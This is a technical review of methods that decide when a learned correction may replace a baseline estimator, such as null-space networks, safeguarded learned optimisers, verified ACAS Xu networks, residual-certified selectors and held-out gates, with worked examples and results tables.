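A badly wrong answer may be impossible to correct. Suppose a drone is in one of two parallel tunnels 20 metres apart, and its measurements fit both equally well. The baseline returns the midpoint, and the measurements can't show which way to move it. If the baseline were instead much closer to the truth but had a steady bias, a correction could learn to remove that bias.

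| | True position (equally likely) | Baseline | Best prediction | Mean squared error | After the best correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tunnels | −10 or 10 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Steady bias | 0 or 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

In the tunnels, moving the answer r metres towards one side gives a squared error of either (10 − r)² or (10 + r)². These average 100 + r², so any correction increases the average squared error. In the second case, the error is much smaller, but the best correction removes four-fifths of it.

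Pham Cong and colleagues tested this with 12 artificial classification problems in which they knew π(x). They held the uncorrected accuracy near 65% and varied how much of the error came from ambiguity and how much from bias. The gain in accuracy correlated with the size of the gap at 0.99. The gain was 11 percentage points in the problem with the most bias and zero in the one with the most ambiguity. A gate that applied corrections wherever the baseline looked least certain would tend to choose cases like the tunnels. GUARD's gate instead uses a learned score for whether the correction is likely to help.

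More information can change the limit. If the corrector also reads a sensor that distinguishes the tunnels, x changes, and so does the best prediction.

Richer inputs can also supply training targets when true values are missing, and Jin and colleagues used full-view scans this way. Pham Cong and colleagues give a condition under which this works: the richer model's errors must average to zero across cases with the same inputs to the poorer model. When the richer model was accurate, training on its outputs instead of true labels changed the accuracy gain by at most 0.3 percentage points. On a benchmark for recognising activities from body-worn sensors, where the richer model was right only 61% of the time, using its outputs instead of true labels reduced the gain from 17.8 points to 5.6.

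### Changing only what the measurements leave open

In imaging, a designer can stop the correction from contradicting the measurements. Suppose a matrix A turns the true image y into the scanner's readings. With few views, many images give the same readings, and the difference between any two of them is an image n with An = 0. These undetectable differences make up the null space of A. Schwab, Antholzer and Haltmeier (2018), in *Deep Null Space Learning for Inverse Problems*, proposed a network that can change only this part of the image. It returns

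b(x) + P r(x), with P = I − A⁺A,

where A⁺, the pseudo-inverse, turns readings into the smallest image that fits them. P strips out of the proposed correction everything the scanner could have detected. Since AP = 0,

A(b(x) + P r(x)) = A b(x),

and the corrected image fits the readings exactly as well as the baseline image does.

The baseline may fit the readings poorly. Haltmeier and Hwang (2026) note in *Data-Consistent Learning of Inverse Problems* that filtered back projection doesn't reproduce the readings when views are missing. A null-space network placed after it would leave that misfit unchanged.

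A good fit also doesn't make the new detail true. Suppose a scanner measures only the sum of two pixels and reads 10. The baseline returns (5, 5). A network proposes adding (3, 1), and P reduces this to (1, −1), the part that doesn't change the sum. The answer becomes (6, 4). If the true image is (2, 8), the correction has raised the squared error from 18 to 32, even though both answers fit the measurement perfectly. P would also leave a proposal of (1000, −1000) unchanged, so limiting the damage requires a separate cap in addition to the null-space restriction.

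Schwab and colleagues proved that, as the noise shrinks to zero, the network's images converge to the true image if the network can produce that image, meaning that the image's undetectable part matches what the network would add. An image of a patient with an unusual blood vessel that the scan barely registers may not meet this condition, in which case the theorem does not apply.

*On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (2020) separates false structure into a part that the measurements could reveal and a part in the null space, which comes entirely from the method's prior assumptions about images. A null-space network can add only the second kind. Haltmeier and Hwang think some false detail that agrees with the data is unavoidable, since every reconstruction method has to fill in what was not measured.

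Their small experiment measures the accuracy lost to the restriction and the protection it gives. They trained on 100 artificial images of a striped square and tested on 20 similar images and 20 images of a plain grey square. The baseline was Tikhonov regularisation, a standard formula that penalises large values. The scores are in decibels, and each extra 3 decibels halves the squared error.

| Method | Striped squares (familiar) | Grey squares (unfamiliar) |
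|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.5 | 23.7 |
| Unrestricted correction | 19.2 | 19.8 |
| Null-space correction | 15.9 | 27.3 |

On familiar images, the restriction lost nearly all of the correction's benefit. On unfamiliar ones, the unrestricted correction raised the squared error to about 2.5 times the baseline's, while the restricted one cut the baseline's error by more than half. This is a toy problem, and the improvement on grey squares is partly luck, since nothing in the method ensures that the added detail suits a new kind of image. But the projection does rule out damage to the measured part of the image.

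The network can learn to account for the projection only if the projection is applied during training. *Uncertainty-Aware Null Space Networks for Data-Consistent Image Reconstruction* (2023) notes that this differs from training an ordinary correction and projecting it afterwards. If trained without the projection, a network of limited size would use some of its capacity on changes that the projection later removes.

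### Learning in selected directions

Some baselines return a probability distribution instead of a single answer. A Gaussian process describes an unknown curve or field by a mean and a covariance, and exact formulas update both as measurements arrive. Weber, Sagebiel and Hennig (2026), in *Learn Only Where You Can't Compute*, correct this kind of baseline in stages:

1. A network trained on the prediction residual shifts the mean.
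2. The method compares the stated variance with the actual spread of the remaining errors, direction by direction. It rescales the variance only where the difference is larger than sampling noise would explain.
3. A search finds the few directions in which a more flexible distribution improves the score on validation data. A diffusion model, a type of generative network, learns the distribution in those directions, and the Gaussian stays in all the others.

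The discrepancy left after the first two stages splits exactly into the mismatch within the selected directions, the mismatch in the other directions, and any dependence between the two groups. Even a perfectly trained diffusion model can correct only the first of these.

Weber and colleagues tested the method on an artificial signal with hidden bumps, on smoke blown by an uncertain wind, and on orbits near the Earth and Moon. The score below compares a predicted distribution with the true value, and a lower score is better.

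| Task | Baseline | Mean shift only | All three stages | Diffusion model without the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden bumps | 0.286 | 0.274 | 0.193 | 0.221 |
| Smoke | 0.071 | 0.062 | 0.046 | 0.043 |
| Orbits | 0.159 | 0.118 | 0.082 | 0.179 |

Correcting only along selected directions worked best where the baseline's failure was compact. When the signal had 16 hidden bumps, the search picked exactly 16 of 512 directions every time. A change of wind moves the whole plume, so correcting for it takes coordinated changes across the field. In that case, the correction used 38 or 39 of 1,024 directions and performed almost as well as the unrestricted model.

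The orbits show why such a correction may still need a gate. An older method, which adds a second Gaussian process to absorb the baseline's errors, raised the score from 0.159 to 0.273. Shifting the mean improved the score but increased the drift, from 1.46 to 2.01, in a quantity that should stay constant along each orbit. A designer who checked only the score would have missed this. The full correction reduced the drift to 0.44.

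### Adding to a pretrained network

Xu, Nakada and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Feature Integration is Sufficient to Prevent Negative Transfer*, apply the residual idea to a network that others have trained for a different task. Their method, REFINE, freezes that network and takes its features f(x), the numbers that it computes just before its final output. A second network h(x) learns from labelled cases of the new task, and the prediction is

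g(x) = v·f(x) + u h(x).

Training fits v, u and h together. If the features suit the new task, h only has to learn a small remainder, and if they are useless, h can learn the whole task from the raw input.

The bound limits the expected squared error above the lowest possible. Let n be the number of labelled cases, p the number of features, d the number of inputs and β the smoothness of the unknown function. Let ρ* measure the size and roughness of what the best weighted sum of features leaves unexplained. If the size of h suits ρ*, the excess error is at most of the order of

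ρ*^(2d/(2β+d)) × n^(−2β/(2β+d)) + p/n,

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For d = 3 and β = 1.5 this is ρ*/√n + p/n. With 10,000 labels and 10 features, the two terms are 0.01 ρ* and 0.001, so good features with a ρ* of 0.1 shrink the first term to the size of the second. If the designer doesn't know ρ* and fixes the size of h in advance, the bound has the same rate as training from scratch, plus p/n.

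"Never worse" refers to that rate. In their slides for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, Xu and colleagues describe the aim as falling back to "scratch learning" when the transferred features don't help. The formal result also covers a linear probe, which fits a new linear output layer to the frozen features. It doesn't compare REFINE with the pretrained predictor with its original output, so someone who already relies on that predictor would have to test on held-out data whether REFINE does worse. The bound also includes logarithmic factors. The natural logarithm of 10,000 is about 9, so an error several times that of training from scratch could still satisfy the bound.

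REFINE was more accurate than the no-transfer baseline in six of seven transfers between data sets. For handwritten digits, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 70.0%. The exception was a transfer from a 100-class image data set to a 10-class one, where REFINE reached 54.4% and the no-transfer baseline 56.6%. The frozen features alone gave 38.9%, so REFINE avoided most, but not all, of the negative transfer. When Xu and colleagues randomly changed 80% of the labels used for pretraining, the accuracy of a linear probe fell to 19.5%, while REFINE matched the no-transfer baseline at 56.6%.

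Another test used a network pretrained only on gene activity to identify regions of a lymph node from its cells. REFINE's second network, h, also received each cell's location. With 1,000 labelled cells, REFINE scored about 0.52 on F1, a measure of classification accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.47 for a network trained from scratch with the locations. Methods that only adapted the pretrained features scored between 0.24 and 0.29. They had no access to the locations, so in the terms of the Bayes-gap theorem, their best possible prediction was different from, and worse than, the best one that used the locations.

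## Gates that check the answer itself

A proposed answer is easiest to check in numerical optimisation, because the optimiser can compute the quantity it has to reduce. An estimator cannot compute its error, so its gate has to check a substitute, usually an equation residual, and the guarantee depends on how closely the substitute tracks the error.

### Learned steps in an optimiser

Many applications, such as removing noise from images, solve the same kind of optimisation problem repeatedly with new data. A model trained on past problems can propose steps that reach a solution in far fewer iterations than a general-purpose method. But *Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Classical and Learned Optimizers* (2024) notes that learned optimisers can struggle on new problems and mostly lack guarantees for them. *Safeguarded Learned Convex Optimization* (Heaton, Chen and colleagues, 2020) provides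 a guarantee for convex problems, in which every local minimum is also a global one. Its method keeps a learned step only if the step passes a progress test, and otherwise takes a step of a classical method.

The test needs a classical update rule T that leaves a point unchanged exactly when the point is a solution. For gradient descent, T(z) = z − s∇f(z), where f is the function to minimise and s is a small enough step length. The distance ‖z − T(z)‖ is an equation residual. It is zero at a solution, and computing it does not require the solution.

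1. The method computes the residual of the starting point and stores it as a reference value μ.
2. The learned rule proposes a new point w.
3. The gate accepts w if ‖w − T(w)‖ ≤ θμ, where θ is a constant below 1.
4. If the gate refuses w, the method moves from the current point z to T(z), the classical step.
5. If the residual of the new point is at most θμ, the method lowers μ. It then returns to step 2.

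Heaton and colleagues give five ways to lower μ, and the choice affects how strict the gate is. For example, with f(z) = (z − 3)²/2 and a step length of 1/2, T(z) lies halfway between z and the solution, 3, so the residual is half the distance to the solution. From a start at 11, μ is 4, and with θ = 0.9 the threshold is 3.6. The learned rule proposes 5, and the gate accepts it because its residual is 1. If the next proposal is −3, with a residual of 3, whether the gate accepts it depends on how μ was lowered after the first.

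- If the method has lowered μ to the latest residual, 1, the threshold is 0.9. The gate refuses the proposal, and the method moves to T(5) = 4.
- If the method has lowered μ by only a tenth, to 3.6, the threshold is 3.24. The gate accepts −3, and the distance from the solution grows from 2 to 6.

Heaton and colleagues deliberately allow some steps to make the estimate worse, because a good learned algorithm can get worse for a few steps and still end closer to the solution than one that has to improve at every step.

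They prove that the distance from the current point to the set of solutions tends to zero as the number of steps grows. The proof has two cases. If the gate accepts only finitely many proposals, the method eventually takes only classical steps, which converge by a standard result. If the gate accepts infinitely many, μ shrinks to zero, and so do the residuals of the accepted points. One assumption is that the residual grows without limit far from the origin, which keeps the points in a bounded region. Within that region, any point with a small enough residual is close to a solution. The points stay close during the classical steps between accepted proposals because T never moves a point further from the solutions.

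The theorem doesn't guarantee how close the method will be to the solution after 20 steps, or that it will reach it sooner than the classical method. Learned optimisers usually run for a small, fixed number of steps, so a user who stops there has no guarantee. The safeguarded version can continue with classical steps for as long as the user wants.

In one test, Heaton and colleagues recovered lists of 500 numbers, most of them zero, from 250 noisy measurements. They trained the learned method on lists with about 10% non-zero entries and tested it on lists with about 20% non-zero entries and larger values. On these unfamiliar lists, the method diverged without the gate but converged with it, and the gate intervened only at steps 2, 7 and 12. In another test, on least-squares problems with non-negative solutions, the gate never intervened, even on unfamiliar data.

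In *A Simple Guard for Learned Optimizers*, Prémont-Schwarz and colleagues (2022) base the test on the loss instead of a residual. They prove convergence for smooth, strictly convex losses. They also use the guard to train an image-recognition network, but the theorems do not cover that experiment because the loss of such a network is generally not convex.

### A neural network confined to verified regions

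A gate can also check a learned answer exactly if someone has written down the right answer for every input, as with ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Every second, it uses the other aircraft's position, heading and speed to look up one of five advisories in its tables: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The tables take up about 4 gigabytes, while *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent versions of one widely used flight computer have 512 megabytes of memory.

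Neural networks trained to reproduce the tables need only about 150 megabytes, but they sometimes give a different advisory from the tables. Bak and Tran analysed whole encounters between aircraft and found that the network version of an early prototype was unsafe (*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, 2022).

Damour and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, use the network only where they have verified it against the table. They do most of the work before the flight:

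1. They divide the space of inputs into boxes whose edges come from the table's own grid.
2. For each box, formal verification software works out which advisories the network could give anywhere inside it.
3. If all of these are advisories that the table also gives for that box, the network may handle the box.
4. If the software finds another advisory, or can't rule one out, the designers keep the table's entries for the box.

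In flight, a small program finds the box that contains the current input. If the designers kept the table's advisory for that box, the program returns it. Otherwise, it runs the network. The gate G(x) is therefore a stored list of the boxes with a kept advisory.

To make the verification manageable, Damour and colleagues fixed both aircraft's speeds and considered only horizontal conflicts, which left three inputs and 304,000 boxes to check. A fast approximate tool went through the boxes in about 15 minutes, and exact solvers then took two to three days on those it left undecided. Published sizes for the part of the table that must be kept range from about 4 to 974 kilobytes, which is very small compared with the networks.

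This comes close to guaranteeing "no worse on every case", with the table as the standard of correctness. It falls slightly short because the check compares the sets of advisories given in each box. In 87% of the boxes the table gives a single advisory, and the network must match it. In the others, the network may give any advisory that the table gives somewhere in the box, so it can still disagree with the table at a particular point.

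Christensen and colleagues check individual points instead of boxes. They ran their networks on every grid point of two simplified, open-source systems and stored each point where the network was wrong. The stored points bring agreement on the grid to 100% for any network, but a less accurate network requires a longer list. Their best designs got at least 97% of points right. Together, the network and stored points were almost a thousand times smaller than the horizontal table and more than ten times smaller than the vertical one. However, the check covers only the grid points, whereas a verified box covers every input inside it.

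An average agreement rate would be a poor substitute for either check. When the other aircraft is more than 10,000 feet away, about 95% of the table's advisories are "clear of conflict", which is easy to learn. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) found that the networks were systematically weaker where the table orders a turn. It also notes that keeping pieces of the table reduces the memory savings.

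The method works because the table gives the right answer everywhere and there are few inputs to divide into boxes. It would not catch an error in the table. A CT reconstruction has thousands of inputs, and nobody has a table of the true images.

### Why a small residual can hide a large error

Without such a table, an estimator can usually check only whether its answer fits the measurements and the known equations. Suppose an instrument measures two unknown quantities, recording the first at full strength and the second at a thousandth of its strength, so its matrix is A = diag(1, 0.001). If the true values are (1, 1), the instrument reads (1, 0.001).

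| | Answer | Reading it implies | Equation residual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | (0.9, 1) | (0.9, 0.001) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Corrected | (1, 11) | (1, 0.011) | 0.01 | 10 |

A gate that accepts whichever answer has the smaller residual admits the correction, and the error becomes 100 times larger.

Let σ_max and σ_min be the largest and smallest factors by which A can stretch a vector, here 1 and 0.001. If the measurements contain no noise, the residual is A applied to the error, and so

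residual / σ_max ≤ error ≤ residual / σ_min.

With a residual of 0.1, the baseline's error could be anywhere from 0.1 to 100. With a residual of 0.01, the corrected answer's error could be anywhere from 0.01 to 10. In the example, the baseline's error is 0.1, the lowest in its range, and the corrected answer's error is 10, the highest in its range.

A residual gate can still guarantee an improvement if it demands enough. The corrected answer is certain to be no worse when the top of its range is no higher than the bottom of the baseline's:

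corrected residual ≤ baseline residual / κ, where κ = σ_max / σ_min.

The condition number κ of A is 1,000 here. The correction would have to reduce the residual a thousandfold, but the one in the table reduces it only tenfold.

Noise makes this demand almost impossible to meet. If the noise is at most δ, the rule becomes

corrected residual + δ ≤ (baseline residual − δ) / κ.

With δ = 0.001, even a corrected answer that fits the readings perfectly passes only if the baseline's residual is at least 1.001, which is larger than the whole reading. If σ_min is zero, the residual does not bound the error. Null-space networks make their entire correction in the directions whose singular value is zero.

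When measurements are noisy, comparing residuals also favours any baseline that follows the measurements closely. Suppose the true value is 10 and two measurements of it read 9 and 13. The least-squares answer is their mean, 11, with a residual of √8, or about 2.8. The true value has a residual of √10, or about 3.2. A gate that compares residuals would therefore reject a correction from 11 to 10, even though 10 is the true value.

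### Katende's no-harm selector

Katende (2026), in *No-Harm Physics-Informed Inverse Learning with Residual-Calibrated Uncertainty*, converts residuals into error bounds and compares those. The method applies to problems in which a hidden cause q produces a physical field u, and sensors measure the field at some points. For example, q might be the heat sources along a rod and u the temperature. Each candidate answer consists of both u and q, and Katende computes four residuals for it:

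- The data residual is the distance between the candidate's field and the sensor readings.
- The physics residual measures how far u and q are from satisfying the governing equation.
- The boundary residual does the same for conditions at the edges or at the starting time.
- The optimisation residual is the size of the gradient of the training loss. It is large if training stopped too early.

The link from residuals to error is an assumption called *conditional stability*. Let q* and u* be the true cause and field, and let H turn a field into sensor readings. The assumption is that there are constants C and p, with p between 0 and 1, such that every candidate in a declared class satisfies

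‖q − q*‖ ≤ C (‖Hu − Hu*‖ + physics residual + boundary residual)^p.

In the example with two quantities, p = 1 and C = 1/σ_min = 1,000. For a real problem, someone has to prove or compute the constants, and they may exist only for a restricted class, such as smooth sources.

The formula contains the true readings Hu*, which nobody knows. But if the noise is at most δ, the triangle inequality gives ‖Hu − Hu*‖ ≤ data residual + δ. Substituting this produces a certificate that the system can compute, which Katende calls a radius:

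B = C (data residual + physics residual + boundary residual + δ)^p.

The selector returns the learned answer if

B_learned ≤ B_baseline + ε,

where ε is a tolerance that the user chooses, and otherwise returns the baseline. The proof that the output's error is at most B_baseline + ε takes two lines. If the selector accepts, the error is at most B_learned, which the rule limits to B_baseline + ε. If it refuses, the output is the baseline, whose error is at most B_baseline.

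As with any guarantee about bounds, the error itself may rise. In the two-quantity example, the baseline's radius is 1,000 × 0.1 = 100 and the corrected answer's is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. Both radii are valid bounds and the selector accepts the corrected answer, so the error rises from 0.1 to 10. The theorem still holds because 10 is less than 100.

When ε = 0, as in all of Katende's tests, the selector also makes the same decisions as a plain residual gate. The constants C, p and δ are the same for both answers, so the answer with the smaller sum of residuals always has the smaller radius. The stability assumption allows an error bound, but it doesn't help the selector distinguish good corrections from bad ones.

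The same certificate could support a stronger rule, which accepts the learned answer only if D ≥ 2B_learned, where D is the distance between the two answers and can be computed by the system. By the triangle inequality, the baseline's error is at least D minus the learned answer's error, and therefore at least D − B_learned. When D ≥ 2B_learned, the baseline's error is at least B_learned, so the learned answer cannot be worse. In the example, D is about 10 and 2B_learned is 20, so the rule rejects the harmful correction.

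The stronger rule would rarely accept a candidate unless the radii were much smaller. In Katende's main source-recovery test, the accepted candidate has a radius of 4.93. Its actual error is probably near 0.11, the typical size of the random change that produced it. The rule would accept it only if the two answers were almost 10 apart.

In the source-recovery tests, the radius that decides acceptance is 0.05 times the physics residual plus 0.01 times the optimisation residual. The proof covers the unweighted radius. Weights below 1 can make the radius smaller than the proven bound, which weakens the certificate.

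The other detail is that solvers often check the governing equation only at sample points. Katende allows for this with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of a sample mean. Suppose the squared physics residual never exceeds m, and the checker draws N new random points after fixing the candidate. Then, with probability at least 1 − ζ, the mean squared residual over the whole domain is at most

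sample mean + m √(ln(1/ζ) / (2N)).

In a test where the true mean was 0.225, the 95% limit was 1.08 with 20 points and 0.31 with 2,000. Here m was the peak of an artificial residual that Katende had defined in full. For a real candidate, a narrow spike between the sample points could exceed any ceiling estimated from them.

### What the selector accepted

Katende ran the selector on 21,000 simulated problems of recovering a source described by 10 numbers. The problems varied in the number of sensors, the noise, the error in the candidate's source, and the consistency between the candidate's source and field.

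| Outcome | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, and better than the baseline | 1,221 | 5.81% |
| Accepted, but worse | 14 | 0.07% |
| Refused, although better | 11,499 | 54.76% |
| Refused, and not better | 8,266 | 39.36% |

The selector accepted 5.88% of candidates, and 98.87% of those were better than the baseline in hindsight. The joint rate of harm, measured across all candidates, was 0.07%, and the rate per accepted candidate was 1.13%. But the selector used the learned answer in fewer than a tenth of the 12,720 trials where that answer was better.

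Most of the refusals came from trials in which Katende made the candidate's field inconsistent with its own source. These were three-quarters of the trials, and the selector refused all 15,750 candidates in them, although about 60% had a more accurate source than the baseline. In this problem, a solver can compute the matching field directly from the source, which would remove the physics residual without changing the source estimate. Many of the refusals may therefore be weak evidence about the method. In the remaining 5,250 trials, the selector accepted 23.5% of candidates, and 14 of these acceptances were harmful.

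Katende also made the candidates by adding errors to the true source instead of training networks to produce them, and in a sixth of the trials the added source error was zero. The 98.87% therefore describes how the selector sorted artificial errors. A physics-informed network is trained to reduce the same data and physics residuals that the selector checks, so the errors left after training may tend to be those with small residuals, which a residual gate is least likely to catch.

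A test on heat flow shows what such an error looks like. The unknown is the initial temperature along a rod, and the sensors take readings later, after the heat has spread. One candidate was close to the truth. Another had the same error plus a fine ripple that the true temperature did not have. The longer the heat spreads, the less of the ripple reaches the sensors.

| Time of measurement | Share of the ripple left | Radius, good candidate | Radius, with ripple |
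|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | about half | 0.149 | 0.669 |
| 0.08 | about 6% | 0.118 | 0.161 |
| 0.16 | under 0.5% | 0.2388 | 0.2389 |

At the final time, the two candidates had relative errors of 13% and 97% but almost identical radii. The selector rejected both because the baseline's radius was only 0.046. With a slightly worse-fitting baseline, whose radius was 0.24, it would have accepted both.

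The ripple's radius of 0.239 is not a valid bound, because on Katende's grid the ripple alone has a size of about 1.17, roughly five times the radius. The stability constant holds only for combinations of eight smooth waves, and the ripple is much finer than any of them. A gate of this kind therefore has to check that a candidate belongs to the declared class before using the radius.

For another problem, recovering a material property from a measured field, Katende computed the stability constant at the true coefficients, which nobody would know in practice. This did not affect which candidates the selector accepted, since the constant is the same on both sides of the comparison, but it did affect the reported error bounds.

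In the CT test, the selector refused a candidate that was more accurate than the baseline. The candidate had a relative error of 1.9%, but its radius was 7.92, compared with 6.52 for the baseline. The baseline was a least-squares fit with a small penalty on large values, so the advantage that noise gives to baselines that fit the data closely may explain part of this result.

### A filter that knows its own constant

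A residual check is much more useful if the constant that links residual to error is small and known. Ji and colleagues' model corrects the gain of a Kalman filter, and the filter's equations supply such a constant.

Let P be the covariance of the filter's prediction, H the matrix that turns a state into measurements, and R the covariance of the measurement noise. The exact gain K solves

K S = P Hᵀ, where S = H P Hᵀ + R.

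For any proposed gain L, the equation residual is

ρ = L S − P Hᵀ = (L − K) S,

and therefore ‖L − K‖ ≤ ‖ρ‖ / σ_min(S). The term H P Hᵀ can only add variance, so σ_min(S) is at least the smallest noise variance in R, which the engineer specified in advance. Call that variance v. If the filter can tolerate a gain error of t, the gate accepts L when

‖ρ‖ ≤ v t.

Any gain that passes is within the tolerance t of the exact gain. In the earlier drone example, which has a single measurement, P = 4 and R = 12, so S = 16 and the exact gain is 0.25. Suppose the learned correction leads to a gain of 0.3. The residual is 0.3 × 16 − 4 = 0.8, so the certified limit on the error is 0.8/12, or about 0.067. The true error is 0.05. The gate accepts this gain if t is 0.07 but rejects it if t is 0.06, even though the true error is within that tolerance.

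The test uses only L, S and P Hᵀ, so it applies equally to a gain from a neural network, a conventional solver or a quantum computer. Ji and colleagues recompute the residual from the corrected gain and allow for rounding errors. The fallback is a direct solution by Cholesky factorisation, a standard exact method, and it must pass the same test.

A gain that passes at one step may still affect later ones. In the drone example, using 0.3 instead of 0.25 raises the post-update error variance from 3 to 3.04. The next prediction starts from this larger variance, which changes the next exact gain. The test does not measure that change because it compares L with the exact gain for the current variance. Ji and colleagues prove that the total excess error over a run is still at most a weighted sum of contributions from the individual residuals. The proof assumes a fixed linear model, the same starting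 point as the exact filter, and gains that don't depend on the measurements. The bound is relative to the exact filter for the stated model, so it gives no protection if that model is wrong.

Ji and colleagues evaluated the learned correction separately from the gate on their simulated power network, which has 27 state variables and 64 measurements. They stopped the solver after a few iterations, corrected its gain, and looked at the steps where the uncorrected gain was outside the tolerance but a permitted correction could bring it within.

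| Relative tolerance | Solver iterations | Corrected gains within tolerance | Of these, accepted by the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 | 100% | 81.2% |
| 0.001 | 6 | 100% | 94.5% |
| 0.001 | 7 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 2 | 100% | 84.3% |
| 0.01 | 3 | 100% | 98.0% |
| 0.01 | 4 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 100% | 95.0% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |

The learned correction succeeded on all of these steps, so every refusal was unnecessary. At the strictest tolerance, two more solver iterations made the residuals small enough for the cautious test to accept every gain. The extra iterations therefore mainly proved that the gains were good enough. A tighter lower bound on σ_min(S) might have avoided some of these iterations.

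The corrected filter can also pass the test and still be less accurate than the uncorrected one. Ji and colleagues compared the corrected and uncorrected solvers, each at the smallest number of iterations that avoided the fallback entirely. On larger networks with very few measurements, the corrected version sometimes ended up further from the exact filter because it had stopped earlier. Both versions met the tolerance, which is all the gate enforces.

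The correction made the complete calculation 14% to 25% faster than the same solver without it, including the time spent on the checks. Stopping the uncorrected solver equally early was the slowest option at every tolerance, because the gate then rejected many gains and the system had to do the direct solve as well. But on a problem of this size, using the fallback from the start, which solves the equations directly, was faster than the learned correction at all four tolerances timed.

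## Gates that compare the two on held-out data

An engineer who holds labelled cases out of training can measure the error directly instead of relying on an equation residual. But a harmful correction may look helpful on those cases by chance, and the decision to use it then applies to every future case.

### Zhou's Safe Residual Estimator

Zhou's Safe Residual Estimator uses perhaps the simplest gate of this kind. Its baseline can be any fixed predictor, such as a large pretrained model that users can query but not modify.

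1. The engineer splits the n labelled cases into a training part and a held-out part. Zhou holds out 20%.
2. On the training part, a model learns to predict the residual y − b(x) by least squares.
3. On the held-out part, the engineer adds up the squared errors of b(x) and, separately, those of b(x) + r(x).
4. If the corrected total is smaller, the system uses the correction on all future cases. Otherwise it always returns b(x).

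The gate requires no minimum margin. If the total squared error on 20 held-out cases is 50 for the baseline and 49 for the corrected answers, the gate accepts the correction, even though chance could easily produce a difference that small.

### When a correction is worth learning

Zhou also works out how much any method could gain from the labels. Let δ be the root-mean-square difference between the baseline and the true function, d the number of inputs and β the smoothness of the residual. The baseline itself can be as irregular as it likes. No method can guarantee an expected squared error below a constant times

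min(δ², n^(−2β/(2β+d))).

The first term is the error from returning the baseline, and the second is the error from learning the residual with n noisy labels.

The second term comes from details of the residual that are too small to detect. Suppose the input space is divided into m^d equal cells and the residual has a small bump in some of them. Smoothness limits the height of a bump to about m^(−β). Each cell contains about n/m^d labelled cases, so the noise in a cell after averaging is about √(m^d/n), and lower bumps can't be detected. The height limit equals the noise when m = n^(1/(2β+d)), which gives a height of n^(−β/(2β+d)). Squaring this height gives the second term. If δ is smaller than this height, the bumps have to be lower still, and the unavoidable error is about δ².

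The correction is therefore worth learning when δ exceeds roughly n^(−β/(2β+d)). With one input and β = 1, the threshold for 1,000 cases is 0.1, ignoring constants, and halving it takes 8 times as many cases. With 20 inputs, the threshold is 0.73, and halving it takes about 4 million times as many.

The engineer doesn't know δ, so they can't check which side of the threshold applies. Zhou proves that, even so, the gated estimator's expected squared error is at most a constant times the same minimum, plus a term of order 1/n from choosing on held-out data.

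### The oracle inequality

The bound for the gate alone is an oracle inequality, which compares a rule with someone who already knows the better option. Let m now be the number of held-out cases, and measure each error as the mean squared distance from the true function. For any γ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − ζ over the held-out cases,

error of the chosen answer ≤ (1 + γ) × (smaller of the two errors) + C log(2/ζ)/m.

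A simple case shows where a cost of order 1/m comes from. Suppose the baseline is exactly right, the correction adds a to every answer, and the labels have normal noise ε with standard deviation σ. On one held-out case the loss change is

(ε − a)² − ε² = a² − 2aε.

The gate admits the correction if the average noise exceeds a/2, which has probability Φ(−a√m/(2σ)), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The expected harm is a² times that probability. A small a does little harm, and the gate nearly always rejects a correction with a large a, so the expected harm peaks in between, at about 0.66σ²/m when a ≈ 2.4σ/√m.

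The factor 1 + γ matters when the baseline is far from perfect. Suppose the baseline's answers are all too low by 1, and the correction makes them too high by slightly more than 1. The two errors are almost equal, but the answers are far apart, so the noise affects the comparison much more. With σ = 1 and 100 held-out cases, the gate can raise the expected squared error by about 0.07, compared with at most 0.0066 when the baseline is perfect. This increase also shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√m.

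A lemma in Zhou's appendix omits the factor, and this example contradicts the lemma when m is large. The printed proof uses a deviation of order log(2/ζ)/m, but the inequality it relies on supports only the square root of that. A standard argument about the difference between the two losses proves the theorem with the factor included, but C must then grow as γ approaches zero. The guarantee is best read as a loss at most a few per cent worse than the better candidate's, plus a term of order 1/m.

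### Why the cost cannot vanish

Even a better gate cannot entirely remove the added error. If the truth equals the fixed baseline, the baseline has zero error, so any rule that sometimes returns something else has a positive expected error.

Any gate that sometimes admits a correction does worse than the baseline for at least one true function. A gate could avoid this only by never departing from the baseline when the baseline is exactly right. But with normally distributed noise, any set of labels that could arise under one true function could also arise under another, so such a gate would never depart at all. The argument applies only when the baseline is fixed and the labels are noisy. It fails when the baseline is itself estimated from noisy data, because such a baseline is almost never exactly right.

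Splitting the data also leaves fewer cases for training the correction. If a fraction ρ is held out, the learning term grows by a factor of (1 − ρ)^(−2β/(2β+d)). For ρ = 0.2 and β about equal to d, Zhou gives this factor as 1.16 in one place and 1.11 in another. The formula gives 1.16. In a test with 200 cases, the error was stable when Zhou held out between 15% and 30%. Holding out less made the choice between the correction and the baseline noisy, and holding out more than half left too little data to learn from.

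### Zhou's measurements

Zhou tested the method on artificial problems with a known answer. The last column below shows results for a weighted average of the baseline and a model trained from scratch, with the weight tuned on held-out data. All figures except the fallback rate are mean squared errors.

| Inputs, labels, δ | Baseline | Correction without gate | Gated | Fallback rate | Weighted average |
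|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 20, 0 | 0 | 0.0335 | 0.0027 | 65% | 0.0007 |
| 1, 20, 0.1 | 0.0100 | 0.0368 | 0.0118 | 60% | 0.0096 |
| 1, 20, 0.8 | 0.640 | 0.0857 | 0.0971 | 5% | 0.145 |
| 1, 20, 1.5 | 2.250 | 0.146 | 0.146 | 0% | 0.170 |
| 20, 100, 0.5 | 0.248 | 0.263 | 0.250 | 60% | 0.253 |
| 20, 100, 1 | 0.994 | 1.026 | 1.007 | 60% | 0.485 |

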